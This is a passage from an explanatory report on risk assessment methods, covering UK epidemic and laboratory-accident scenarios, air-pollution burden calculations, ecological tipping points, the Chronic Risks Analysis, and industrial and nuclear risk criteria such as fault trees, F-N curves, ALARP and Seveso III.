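| Combined winter diseases | 60,000 more deaths than expected | Significant impact |
| Avian influenza, contained | 2,000 human cases and 500 deaths | Limited impact |
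| Drug-resistant fungal infection in ten hospitals | Hundreds of bloodstream infections, tens of deaths | Limited impact |
| Drug-resistant gonorrhoea | 100,000 cases, 5% resistant to the main antibiotic | Minor impact |

Averaging scores across measures can make a scenario's overall rating lower than its score for deaths alone. Avian influenza would score 3, or "moderate" (201 to 1,000 deaths), on deaths alone, but its overall impact is "limited" because the scenario does less damage on other measures. The winter scenario far exceeds the 5,001 deaths needed for the top score, but its overall rating is one step below "catastrophic".

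The two pandemics rank highest partly because of the scenarios UKHSA chose. It acknowledges that it did not model a pandemic for every route of transmission, and that this may bias the results towards respiratory disease. The Ebola scenario involves four patients, all of whom survive. Comparing it with an influenza pandemic shows how UKHSA expects each disease to behave in the UK, where hospitals can isolate Ebola patients and the virus is unlikely to keep spreading. The comparison does not show how severe a new sexually transmitted or insect-borne pandemic could be. UKHSA also left out a wholly hypothetical "Disease X" because it judged its method unsuitable, and it expects that such a disease would resemble one of the existing scenarios. The ranking is less useful for unexpected diseases, which pandemic planners worry about most, than for known ones.

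Low ratings can also be temporary. The mosquito that carries dengue in southern Europe has not established itself in the UK, so diseases like dengue are rated low for the next five years. UKHSA expects the risk to grow as the climate warms, and warns that neglecting it now could make the problem larger later.

### Animal disease, plant pests and laboratory accidents

For animal disease, analysts often treat the farm as the unit of spread and estimate how many other farms each infected farm will infect. Much of the loss comes from the response to an outbreak. In the UK government's scenario for foot and mouth disease, dealers move infected sheep before anyone notices symptoms, and officials may then have to cull about 1.9 million animals on more than 2,900 premises. The 2001 outbreak led to the culling of over 6 million. The scenario is smaller because the government has since tightened controls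 on moving livestock. Few published worst-case scenarios explicitly account for the effect of a safeguard in this way.

Plant health specialists assess in stages whether a pest could enter the country, whether it could establish itself in the local climate, how fast it would then spread and what it would cost. The UK register has scenarios for *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that insects carry between plants, and for the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees. Establishment is usually the most important stage, because a pest that survives its first winters may be impossible to remove.

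Laboratory accidents need a different method because the pathogen and its location are already known. In principle, an assessor multiplies the number of laboratories by the rate of accidental infections in each and by the chance that one infection starts an outbreak. If 50 laboratories work with a virus, each has one accidental infection every 500 years on average, and one infection in 100 starts an outbreak, there would be about one infection every ten years and one outbreak every thousand years. In practice, the data for this calculation are poor because no worldwide system requires laboratories to report accidents.

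*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, 2024) draws on journals and news reports, and lists 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. These are minimum figures, and they come disproportionately from countries where people publish such incidents. The UK's first Ebola case, in 1976, was a laboratory infection. In 2007 foot and mouth virus reached farms in Surrey from the Pirbright laboratory site, where investigators found leaking drains. The national register lists laboratory releases under accidents and foot and mouth under animal health, so the Pirbright outbreak belongs under both headings.

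Most laboratory accidents infect only one worker. The rare ones that spread further account for most of the risk, as rare large outbreaks do for natural epidemics, but there are even fewer past cases to study. Many virologists think the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it closely matched viruses from the 1950s. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. With so few events on record, a single pandemic from a laboratory would greatly change any estimate of the risk. For an engineered organism, an assessor might have no comparable past outbreak to use.

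## How slow environmental hazards are assessed

An epidemic or a laboratory escape has a beginning, so an assessor can ask how likely it is to start within five years and how much harm it would do. Those questions work badly for air pollution, because people in every British city already breathe polluted air. The likelihood is therefore 100 per cent, and the harm continues all year with no point at which anyone would declare an emergency. Doctors also cannot identify the victims, because someone who dies of heart disease after decades beside a busy road looks the same in the statistics as someone who would have died anyway.

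Land degradation and biodiversity loss are also slow compared with the period most assessments cover. A field that loses a millimetre of topsoil a year loses half a centimetre in five years, which few officials would rate as serious, but it loses ten centimetres in a century, which could ruin it. Some of the damage also appears in the records of other hazards. Degraded soil absorbs less rain, for example, so part of the cost may be counted as flood damage.

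Slow environmental hazards are better assessed by estimating their burden, meaning the harm that current conditions cause each year. The method is most developed for air pollution.

### From concentration to deaths

An exposure-response assessment combines a measured concentration with a published estimate of how risk rises with concentration. For air pollution, the usual measure is PM2.5, the mass of particles less than 2.5 micrometres across in each cubic metre of air.

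The first step is to measure what people breathe. England's environment department, Defra, does this with monitoring stations in places typical of where people live. Defra's *Air quality statistics in the UK, 1987 to 2025* (2026) reports a three-year average exposure of 7.51 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). Averaging over three years smooths out the effects of unusual weather.

The second step is to choose a relative risk. The Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants (COMEAP), which advises the government, recommends a relative risk of 1.08 per 10 µg/m³ in its *Statement on quantifying mortality associated with long-term exposure to PM2.5* (January 2022). This means that a population breathing air with 10 µg/m³ more fine particles has an 8 per cent higher death rate, other things being equal.

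The third step converts the relative risk into a share of deaths. Because the risk multiplies, a difference of c µg/m³ raises the death rate by a factor of RR^(c/10). If 100 people would have died in clean air, 100 × RR^(c/10) die in polluted air. The attributable fraction (AF) is the extra deaths divided by all the deaths that occur:

AF = (RR^(c/10) − 1) / RR^(c/10) = 1 − RR^(−c/10)

The last step is to multiply this fraction by the baseline, which is the number of deaths from all causes. ONS's *Death registration summary statistics, England and Wales* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics, gives 570,988 deaths in 2025. Compared with air containing no fine particles at all:

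- attributable fraction: 1 − 1.08^(−0.751) = 0.056, or 5.6 per cent;
- attributable deaths: 570,988 × 0.056 = about 32,000 a year.

This calculation is rough because it applies England's exposure to Wales, where the air is slightly cleaner, and includes deaths at all ages, whereas England's official indicator covers people aged 30 and over.

COMEAP explains that air pollution contributes to many more than 32,000 deaths, usually alongside other causes, and prefers to describe the result as "an effect equivalent to" that number of deaths at typical ages. The figure is therefore not a count of otherwise healthy people whom pollution killed. The Royal College of Physicians' *A breath of fresh air* gives a central estimate for the UK in 2019 of 36,000 deaths, or about 413,000 lost years of life, from fine particles and nitrogen dioxide combined. That is more than eleven years per death, but if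 the loss fell evenly on the roughly 600,000 people who die in the UK each year, each would lose about eight months. The calculation cannot show how the loss is actually distributed.

The same formula can estimate the benefit of a policy. Cutting PM2.5 by 1 µg/m³ would lower the death rate by about 0.8 per cent, or around 4,400 deaths a year at the current baseline. The full effect would take time because past exposure continues to harm people. COMEAP assumes that 30 per cent of the reduction in risk comes in the first year, 50 per cent over the next four and the rest over years 6 to 20. There would therefore be about 1,300 fewer deaths in the first year and 3,500 fewer in the fifth. The people who benefit will still die eventually, so the lasting gain is longer life.

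### Cause, low doses and the reference level

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The European Respiratory Society (2022) recommended that analysts also test a relative risk of 1.118, from a large group of European studies. The table below shows the total for this relative risk and several others, using the same exposure and 570,988 deaths.

| Assumption | Relative risk per 10 µg/m³ | Reference level | Attributable deaths |
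|---|---|---|---|
| COMEAP's recommendation | 1.08 | 0 | 32,100 |
| Lower end of COMEAP's interval | 1.06 | 0 | 24,400 |
| Upper end of COMEAP's interval | 1.09 | 0 | 35,800 |
| European studies | 1.118 | 0 | 45,900 |
| Adjusted for nitrogen dioxide | 1.02 | 0 | 8,400 |
| Only exposure above WHO's guideline | 1.08 | 5 µg/m³ | 10,900 |

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to decades of cleaner or dirtier air, so they follow large groups for years and compare death rates at different pollution concentrations. Poorer people often live in more polluted places and die younger for other reasons, so researchers have to adjust for income, smoking and many other factors, and some of these adjustments will be incomplete. COMEAP's figure of 1.08 comes from a review by Chen and Hoek that combined 25 studies and found similar effects in three regions of the world. This consistency makes it less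 likely that one country's social divisions explain the whole result.

Separating the effect of one pollutant from that of another is harder. Traffic produces both fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, so people who breathe more of one usually breathe more of the other. In the five studies that reported an adjustment for nitrogen dioxide, the adjustment lowered the combined relative risk for particles from 1.07 to 1.02. The true figure may not be 1.02, because it is hard to divide an effect statistically between two causes that rise and fall together. COMEAP thinks the particles probably cause most of the effect, but advises against adding separate death tolls for the two pollutants because that would probably count some deaths twice. The mixture of particles also varies from place to place. Colonna, Koutrakis and colleagues (2022) caution that applying results to places with few studies of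 their own may involve considerable uncertainty.

England's average PM2.5 concentration of 7.51 µg/m³ is low by world standards, so the shape of the curve linking PM2.5 to deaths matters most at low concentrations. COMEAP considered three large research projects in *Shape of the concentration-response curve linking PM2.5 with all-cause mortality* (2025). The Canadian and European projects found that each extra microgram did more harm at low concentrations than at high ones, while the American project found a nearly straight line at low concentrations. A later analysis merged the curves, but they differed so much that COMEAP doubted the result described any real population. The committee kept using a straight line.

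A dose-response curve that is steeper at low doses would raise the estimated burden in a country like the UK. It would also make a cut of 1 µg/m³ look more valuable in a clean village than beside a polluted road, and a government that prioritised cuts on this basis could widen the gap in air quality between the two. COMEAP found no evidence of a safe threshold and recommends further cuts even where the air already meets legal limits.

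The reference level is the concentration that assessors compare with the present one. COMEAP used to offer a cut-off of 7 µg/m³, the lowest level that researchers had studied well. It now recommends counting effects all the way down to zero, since newer studies include people exposed to only about 3 µg/m³. The European Environment Agency's *Air quality improving but just over 180,000 deaths still attributable* (2025) instead counts only exposure above the WHO guideline of 5 µg/m³. Using that reference level reduces the estimate in the England and Wales example by two-thirds.

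Zero exposure is a sensible reference level for estimating the whole health burden of particulate pollution, but no government could achieve it. According to Defra's *Particulate matter (PM10/PM2.5)* (2025), about 15 per cent of the particles people in the UK breathe come from natural sources such as pollen and sea spray, and another third come from other European countries and international shipping. A minister who wants to know how much of the burden domestic policy could prevent needs a higher reference level.

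Changes in method can also create false trends. According to UK SDG data, the official UK site for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, England's indicator now uses a relative risk of 1.08 instead of 1.06 and covers all particles instead of only human-made ones. The old and new series are therefore not comparable. The relative risk may change again, because WHO's *Health risks of air pollution in Europe* (2025) has updated the guidance for its European region.

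### Ecological thresholds

In the air pollution formula, a little more exposure always does a little more harm, but some ecosystems change abruptly. A shallow lake can absorb phosphorus from farms and sewage for years and remain clear, then turn green with algae within a few seasons. This happens partly because phosphorus builds up in the mud. Once algae take over and the deep water loses its oxygen, the mud releases phosphorus back into the water, which feeds more algae.

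Ecologists often use a simple model of this process:

dx/dt = a − 0.6x + x² / (1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and a is the inflow from the surrounding land. The term 0.6x is the amount that washes out or settles. The last term is the release from the mud, which is tiny when x is low, rises steeply as x increases, and then levels off. The units are arbitrary, and 0.6 is an illustrative value. The amount of phosphorus in the water stays constant when inflow and release together equal the losses.

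| Inflow (a) | Phosphorus if the lake starts clear | Phosphorus if the lake starts green |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 0.105 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Extending a straight line through the first two results for a clear lake gives an expected level of about 0.33 at an inflow of 0.105. The actual level is three times as high, because the clear state disappears once inflow passes about 0.102. To restore the lake, inflow would have to fall below 0.090, about 12 per cent below that threshold, so returning it to 0.095 would not be enough.

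Average harm per unit of pollution is therefore a poor guide near a threshold. Assessors need to know where the threshold is, how close the system is to it and whether the damage is reversible. Water samples from a healthy lake may reveal little about any of these. PreventionWeb's *Planetary health and disaster risk reduction* summarises an argument for managing both "fast and slow variables". In the lake, algae are the fast variable and phosphorus in the mud is the slow one, so monitoring only the algae could give very late warning. Ecologists disagree about how common such thresholds are, and many ecosystems decline gradually, so assessors need to consider the possibility of a tipping point without assuming there is one.

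### The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, assesses many kinds of slow problems together. It is the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, and accompanies the National Risk Register, which covers acute ones. It lists 26 risks in seven themes, from terrorism and AI to an ageing population. The environmental theme contains climate change, biodiversity loss, competition for critical minerals, and pollution and environmental degradation. Only 25 risks have full entries, because officials were still reviewing the risk from end-to-end encryption.

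The register's method gives each acute risk a likelihood and an impact. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science judged that probabilities were less effective for problems that are already under way and affect many systems at once. They used three kinds of work instead:

- **Evidence review.** Analysts summarised the literature on each risk, and officials and academics challenged their drafts.
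- **Futures work.** The team used existing government scenarios and held workshops to develop ideas where no scenarios existed.
- **Impact mapping.** The team recorded which chronic and acute risks directly affect one another, and whether each link makes the other risk worse or better.

Organisations can run a version of the exercise themselves. The government advises them to pick several chronic risks, possibly at random, write short scenarios that combine them, and follow the consequences over 20 years or more. Choosing risks at random can reveal connections that experts would not have thought to look for. A food company might combine biodiversity loss with reliance on global supply chains, then work out how a shortage of pollinating insects would affect its fruit supply after 3, 5 and 20 years. Participants finish by choosing their three most important actions.

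The entry on biodiversity loss, for example, defines the problem and gives current evidence, including that nearly one in six of 10,008 assessed British species are at risk of disappearing from Great Britain. It also covers the risk to food production. Farming takes up about 69 per cent of UK land, and losing pollinators and insects that eat pests could reduce harvests. The entry lists "dead zones" in coastal waters as a possible development in the near future. In the longer term, invasive species could displace native wildlife as temperatures rise. A diagram shows biodiversity loss and climate change affecting each other, and links biodiversity loss to a greater chance that animal diseases will reach people.

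Biodiversity has no single unit comparable to a death, so the evidence needs careful reading. According to the entry, monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians fell by over 69 per cent between 1970 and 2018. This figure comes from an index that averages rates of change across populations, and is not the share of animals lost. If a colony of 10 birds falls to one while a colony of 1,000 stays the same, this kind of average (a geometric mean) falls by 68 per cent, although fewer than 1 per cent of the birds have disappeared.

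In the mapping, challenges to international institutions directly affect the most other risks, because weak cooperation makes climate change, pollution and terrorism harder to tackle. Competition for critical minerals affects 14 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so the government concludes that this competition needs its own measures. Mapping the links provides useful information that scoring each risk separately would not. But the number of links is a poor measure of a risk's importance, because weak links count as much as strong ones.

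### What is lost without probabilities

Dropping likelihood scores avoids some meaningless numbers. For example, the probability of climate change over five years would be 100 per cent, which would not help anyone decide where to build a sea wall. The format also lets assessors include effects that a single score would hide, such as the health benefits of restoring parks and rivers.

A minister with £100 million to spend on either cleaner air or healthier soil would struggle to compare the two using the pollution entry. It states that soil pollution costs the UK £1.2 billion a year and that public health officials called air pollution the country's greatest environmental threat to public health. It does not include a death toll from air pollution, although UKHSA's *Health Effects of Climate Change (HECC) in the UK* (2023) had already estimated 29,000 to 43,000 deaths a year. The entry also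 mentions that pollution could pass a tipping point and damage freshwater and biodiversity, but does not estimate where that point is or how soon the UK might reach it.

Many of the forecasts are also hard to check, because almost any outcome is consistent with a statement that something "may" or "could" happen over the longer term. The government plans a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, but its analysts will have few numerical forecasts from the first edition to compare with what happened.

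Officials could set priorities without returning to a single likelihood score. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) describes how the UK's independent budget watchdog presents uncertainty through probability ranges, alternative scenarios and tests of individual assumptions. For air pollution, the equivalent would be the annual burden, a range around it and the cost of each microgram removed. For a lake near a tipping point, officials would need the likely range for that point and the cost of staying below it, compared with the cost of restoring the lake after a collapse.

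## How industrial, infrastructure and digital hazards are assessed

Most chemical plants have never had a major accident, so engineers cannot estimate how dangerous a particular plant is from its accident record. Because they know how the plant was built and what it contains, they can instead divide it into valves, pumps, gauges and human tasks, look up how often each one fails, and work out which combinations of failures would release something dangerous. This method, called quantitative risk assessment, works well when parts fail independently and at steady rates. It is less reliable when one event can disable several safeguards together, and it works poorly for software, where a single mistake can stop millions of computers within an hour or two.

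### From failed parts to expected deaths

An assessment starts with a list of what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with no flow, too much flow, reverse flow, high pressure and so on. The list matters more than the later calculations, because they can't include a failure that nobody thought of.

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. In the earlier example of the ammonia tank at the edge of a town, a leak can start in two ways (all numbers are invented). The delivery hose can burst, which happens 0.008 times a year on average, or a driver can overfill the tank. Overfilling takes two failures: the level gauge sticks during a delivery (0.2 times a year) and the automatic cut-off then fails (one time in 100). An "AND gate" in the tree joins these two failures, so the engineer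 multiplies: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 overfills a year. An "OR gate" joins overfilling and the burst hose, so the engineer adds: 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01 leaks a year, or one in a century.

An event tree works forwards from the leak to its possible outcomes. Suppose an emergency valve stops the leak 90 per cent of the time, the wind blows towards the houses 30 per cent of the time, and the warning siren works 80 per cent of the time.

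| After the leak | Calculation | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closes | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Valve fails, wind blows away from houses | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Valve fails, wind blows towards houses, siren works | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.00024 | 5 | 0.0012 |
| Valve fails, wind blows towards houses, siren fails | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.00006 | 60 | 0.0036 |
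| **Total** | | **0.01** | | **0.0048** |

Three-quarters of the expected deaths come from an outcome that would occur about once in 17,000 years. The total in the last column is the potential loss of life, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) describes as one basis for deciding whether a site is acceptable.

The death tolls in the table would come from a model of the release. The model calculates how fast ammonia escapes through a hole of a given size, then how the wind dilutes it. For a steady release at ground level, the simplest formula for the concentration directly downwind is:

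C = Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

Here Q is the rate of release, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz describe how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards at a given distance. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration. Ammonia often escapes as a cold mist that is heavier than air and stays close to the ground, so specialists use more complicated models for it.

Assessors then use the concentration to estimate harm. For ammonia, they commonly square the concentration and multiply it by the exposure time, so ten minutes at a given concentration does about as much harm as 40 minutes at half that concentration. Finally, they count the people in the cloud's path, separately for day and night, and allow for how many are indoors.

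Each step adds uncertainty. In ASSURANCE, a European exercise about 25 years ago, seven teams independently assessed the same ammonia store. Their frequency estimates for some types of leak differed by a factor of more than a hundred. A result such as 0.0048 deaths a year is therefore much less precise than it looks. Such results are more useful for comparing two designs for the same tank, because many of the errors affect both designs equally.

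### Individual risk, societal risk and the F-N curve

Regulators use one measure for who bears the risk and another for whether people would die one at a time or all together, because the expected number of deaths shows neither.

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an accident kills a person at a particular place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, calculates it by multiplying the probability of an accident by the probability that the person dies if it happens. In the ammonia example, gas reaches the houses 0.0003 times a year. If someone in the nearest house who hears no warning then has a one in ten chance of dying, the individual risk there is 0.00003, or about one in 33,000 a year. Planners can draw lines on a map joining places with equal risk.

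Societal risk covers accidents that kill several people. TU Delft illustrates how it differs from individual risk with a car whose technical faults have a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, a death in any given year is very unlikely. If it sells ten million, about 100 people die every year, although the risk to each driver is the same.

An F-N curve shows societal risk by plotting F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. For the ammonia tank, F is 0.0003 for any N from 1 to 5, because both fatal outcomes kill at least five people. It drops to 0.00006 for N from 6 to 60, and to zero above that. Adding up F for every value of N gives 5 × 0.0003 + 55 × 0.00006 = 0.0048, the same expected death toll as before.

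### British and Dutch limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and an operator must reduce them or stop taking them except in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable and comparable to those that people ignore in daily life. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, meaning that people accept them for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

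The upper limit for individual risk is a one in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is one in a million a year for both groups. The upper limits are generous, and HSE acknowledges that they "rarely bite". Even in construction, the actual rate of death in 1999/2000 was one in 21,438.

HSE gives only one numerical criterion for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from a single political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged that the risk to local people was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. The consultants Burnup and Smith note that the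 HSE document defines clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance on societal risk.

The Dutch limits are much stricter on paper. TU Delft gives an individual limit of one in a million a year for homes and schools. For societal risk, the criterion is a line:

F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

Because N is squared, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. This gives extra weight to large disasters. A neutral line would divide by N, so that ten times as many deaths required one-tenth of the frequency. Extending the British point in this neutral way, as analysts often do, allows a comparison:

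| Deaths (N or more) | British limit, extended | Dutch line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 2.5 million years | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years | 10,000 |

The hypothetical ammonia tank would kill 60 people about once in 17,000 years. This frequency is within the British limit but more than 200 times the frequency on the Dutch line. At the nearest house, the risk of one in 33,000 is in Britain's tolerable region but 30 times the Dutch limit.

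In practice the gap is smaller, because the two countries use their limits differently. The British figures are the highest risks a regulator would normally tolerate, and the operator must then reduce the risk further. HSE is also stricter about new housing near an existing plant, since refusing permission costs far less than rebuilding the plant. In the Netherlands the individual limit is binding for homes, but the societal line has served as a reference value that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons.

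The Netherlands changed its approach to group risk when the Environment and Planning Act took effect in January 2024. According to *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), the Act keeps the test of individual risk but replaces group risk with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. IPLO's *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, a government guide for planners, explains that anyone who wants to build in a fire attention area must include protection against radiant heat, the main danger there. An architect can act on this more easily than on a point on an F-N curve. But the areas depend mainly on how far the heat, blast or gas could reach, so they give planners less information about how likely an accident is.

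### As low as reasonably practicable

In the tolerable region, a British operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Usually this means following established good practice, without any calculation. For larger decisions, the operator may compare costs and benefits in monetary terms.

Suppose the owner of the ammonia tank could fit a second emergency valve, which would cut the chance that the leak continues from one in ten to one in 100. This would prevent 90 per cent of the expected deaths, or 0.0043 a year and about 0.11 over 25 years. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure it took from road planning and raised for risks that people particularly dread. At that value the benefit is about £110,000, before counting injuries and damage. The owner would probably still have to fit the valve if it cost £150,000, because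 that is not grossly more than the benefit, but could refuse if it cost £5 million.

The test pushes operators to keep reducing risk even when they are already well inside the limits, which a fixed threshold does not do. Its weakness is that "grossly" has no agreed numerical value, so the result depends on the judgement of the operator and the inspector. The estimated benefit also relies on the assumption that the second valve would fail independently of the first.

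### What Seveso III requires

In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, and in 1982 European governments adopted a directive on industrial accidents that became known as the Seveso Directive. The current version, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), or Seveso III, applies to sites that hold at least the specified quantities of dangerous substances. A site with 50 tonnes of ammonia falls into the lower tier, and one with 200 tonnes falls into the upper tier, where operators have more duties.

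| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Operator of any covered site | Take all necessary measures and be able to prove it; notify the authority of substances and quantities; write and carry out an accident prevention policy |
| Operator of an upper-tier site | Also submit a safety report with possible accident scenarios and review it at least every five years; prepare an emergency plan for the site |
| Public authorities | Examine safety reports; prepare emergency plans for the surrounding area; inspect sites; control building nearby; stop operations where safety measures are seriously deficient |

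Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they base their programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Operators and authorities must test emergency plans at least every three years. People who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must receive clear instructions on what to do, without having to ask. Authorities must look for "domino effects", where an accident at one site could set off another at a neighbouring site.

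The Seveso Directive does not cover military sites, radiation hazards, most mining and offshore work, or transport by road, rail, sea and pipeline. Ammonia can therefore fall under the directive in a storage tank but not on the lorry that delivers it. The directive also defines risk more narrowly than the UN does, as the likelihood of a specific effect.

Seveso III does not set a numerical limit on risk, so Britain and the Netherlands could apply very different criteria while both were EU members. Britain has kept duties similar to the directive's in its own law since leaving.

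The European Commission counted 11,776 Seveso sites in 2018, 8 per cent of them in the UK. If each British site were exactly at HSE's limit, Britain would expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every five years. The worst onshore chemical accident in Britain in the past half-century, at Flixborough in 1974, killed 28 people, so most sites must be far below the limit. A limit for single sites is also little help in deciding how much risk a country should accept from all its sites together. Dutch engineers tried to solve this by starting from a national total. TU Delft shows that the Dutch limit is equivalent to requiring that, across 1,000 installations, expected yearly deaths plus three standard deviations stay below three.

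### Nuclear plants and core damage

Nuclear engineers developed the most detailed form of the method, probabilistic risk assessment. It uses the same fault and event trees, but with thousands of components, and has three levels. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, meaning how often per year of operation a reactor's fuel would overheat and suffer serious damage. Level 2 estimates how often, and how much, radioactive material would then escape from the containment building. Level 3 uses weather and population data to estimate deaths, illness and contaminated land.

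Regulators rely most on core damage frequency because estimating it requires the fewest assumptions. A widely used international target is no more than one in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. Designers of the newest reactors often calculate values below one in a million. The UK nuclear regulator, ONR, has numerical targets for accidents, but they are not legal limits and operators may use alternatives. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, traces the idea of three regions of risk to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

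The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full assessment of reactor risk, estimated the frequency of core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about one core melt would be expected at that rate. Three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, have damaged five reactor cores.

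Whether this refutes the estimate depends on what one counts. If the true average were one, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 per cent, which is low but not negligible. The chance of five or more independent core melts would be only 0.4 per cent, but the three at Fukushima were not independent because one tsunami caused them all. Including partial fuel melts at small early reactors would make the record look worse.

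The comparison is also rough because Chernobyl's design was very different from that of the two American reactors in the 1975 study, and operators have made many improvements since. The record is good evidence that early estimates were too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but it cannot confirm a claim of one in a million for a new design, because even 20,000 reactor-years without an accident would be far too few.

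The method has been better at finding weak points. The 1975 study concluded that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had dominated earlier safety debates. Four years later, a small leak and operator errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

### When failures are not independent

The failure probabilities of separate layers of protection can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If a cooling pump fails one time in 100, two independent pumps should both fail one time in 10,000, and three should all fail one time in a million. But pumps from the same factory can share a manufacturing defect, the same technician may maintain them all wrongly, and a fire or flood can reach them all. Engineers call the resulting breakdowns common-cause failures, and a calculation that ignores them makes the layers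 look safer than they are.

A simple way to include them is the beta factor, β, the share of failures that affect all the pumps at once. With β at 10 per cent and a failure rate of p for each pump, the probability that all n pumps fail is approximately:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Pumps | If independent | With β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |

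The third pump now adds almost nothing. A different kind of pump, with its own power supply in another building, would help much more. But β is hard to estimate, because common-cause failures are rare and depend on details of the site. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, which would have looked separate on a diagram.

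Human errors can be linked in a similar way. Suppose an operator misses a step one time in 100, and a colleague who checks the work also misses an error one time in 100. If the check were independent, an error would get through one time in 10,000. But a colleague who trusts the operator may only glance at the work. When the two depend heavily on each other, a formula from a standard handbook on human error gives the checker a failure probability of (1 + p)/2, where p is the failure probability of an independent check. For p = 0.01 that is about 50 per cent, so an error gets through about one time in 200.

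Analysts can estimate how often an operator will forget a step, but listing all the wrong actions that might seem sensible at the time is much harder. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. An event tree that includes only the failure to start the cooling would not cover an operator reducing it.

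Poor management can weaken every safeguard at once. In Bhopal, India, in 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed an estimated 3,000 people and severely injured over 200,000, according to TU Delft. Other estimates of the deaths are much higher. The storage tank's refrigeration was off, the flare that should have burned escaping gas was disconnected, and the scrubber that should have neutralised it was inadequate. Multiplying the normal failure rates of these three safeguards would have given far too low an estimate of the chance that all three would fail together.

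### Power grids

In a power grid, a fault in one place immediately changes the load everywhere else. Grid operators in most countries therefore plan for the system to survive the sudden loss of any single major component, such as a line or a large power station. They can test this by simulating each loss in turn. Testing every pair of losses is much harder, because a grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs.

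Planners also estimate how often demand will exceed supply. Britain's standard allows an average of no more than three hours a year in which the market cannot meet demand without emergency measures. The standard covers shortages of generating capacity but not the collapse of a network that has plenty of power, so meeting it is weak evidence about the largest blackouts. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which the UK government attributes to a cascading voltage surge, was a collapse of this kind. The government has used lessons from it in the 2026 register, where a national power outage remains a low-likelihood, catastrophic risk.

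### Why software is harder

Two valves of the same type usually wear out and fail on different days, whereas software fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly, and every identical copy fails in the same situations. For such errors, β (the share of failures that affect all copies at once) is close to 100 per cent, and a spare copy gives no protection.

The 1996 launch of the first Ariane 5 rocket is an example. The rocket carried two identical guidance computers, and both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other because its horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path and never produced such a large number, so the software's good record on Ariane 4 did not show that it would work on Ariane 5.

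Having separate teams write different programs for the same task improves reliability, but by less than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would suggest. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of one program. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

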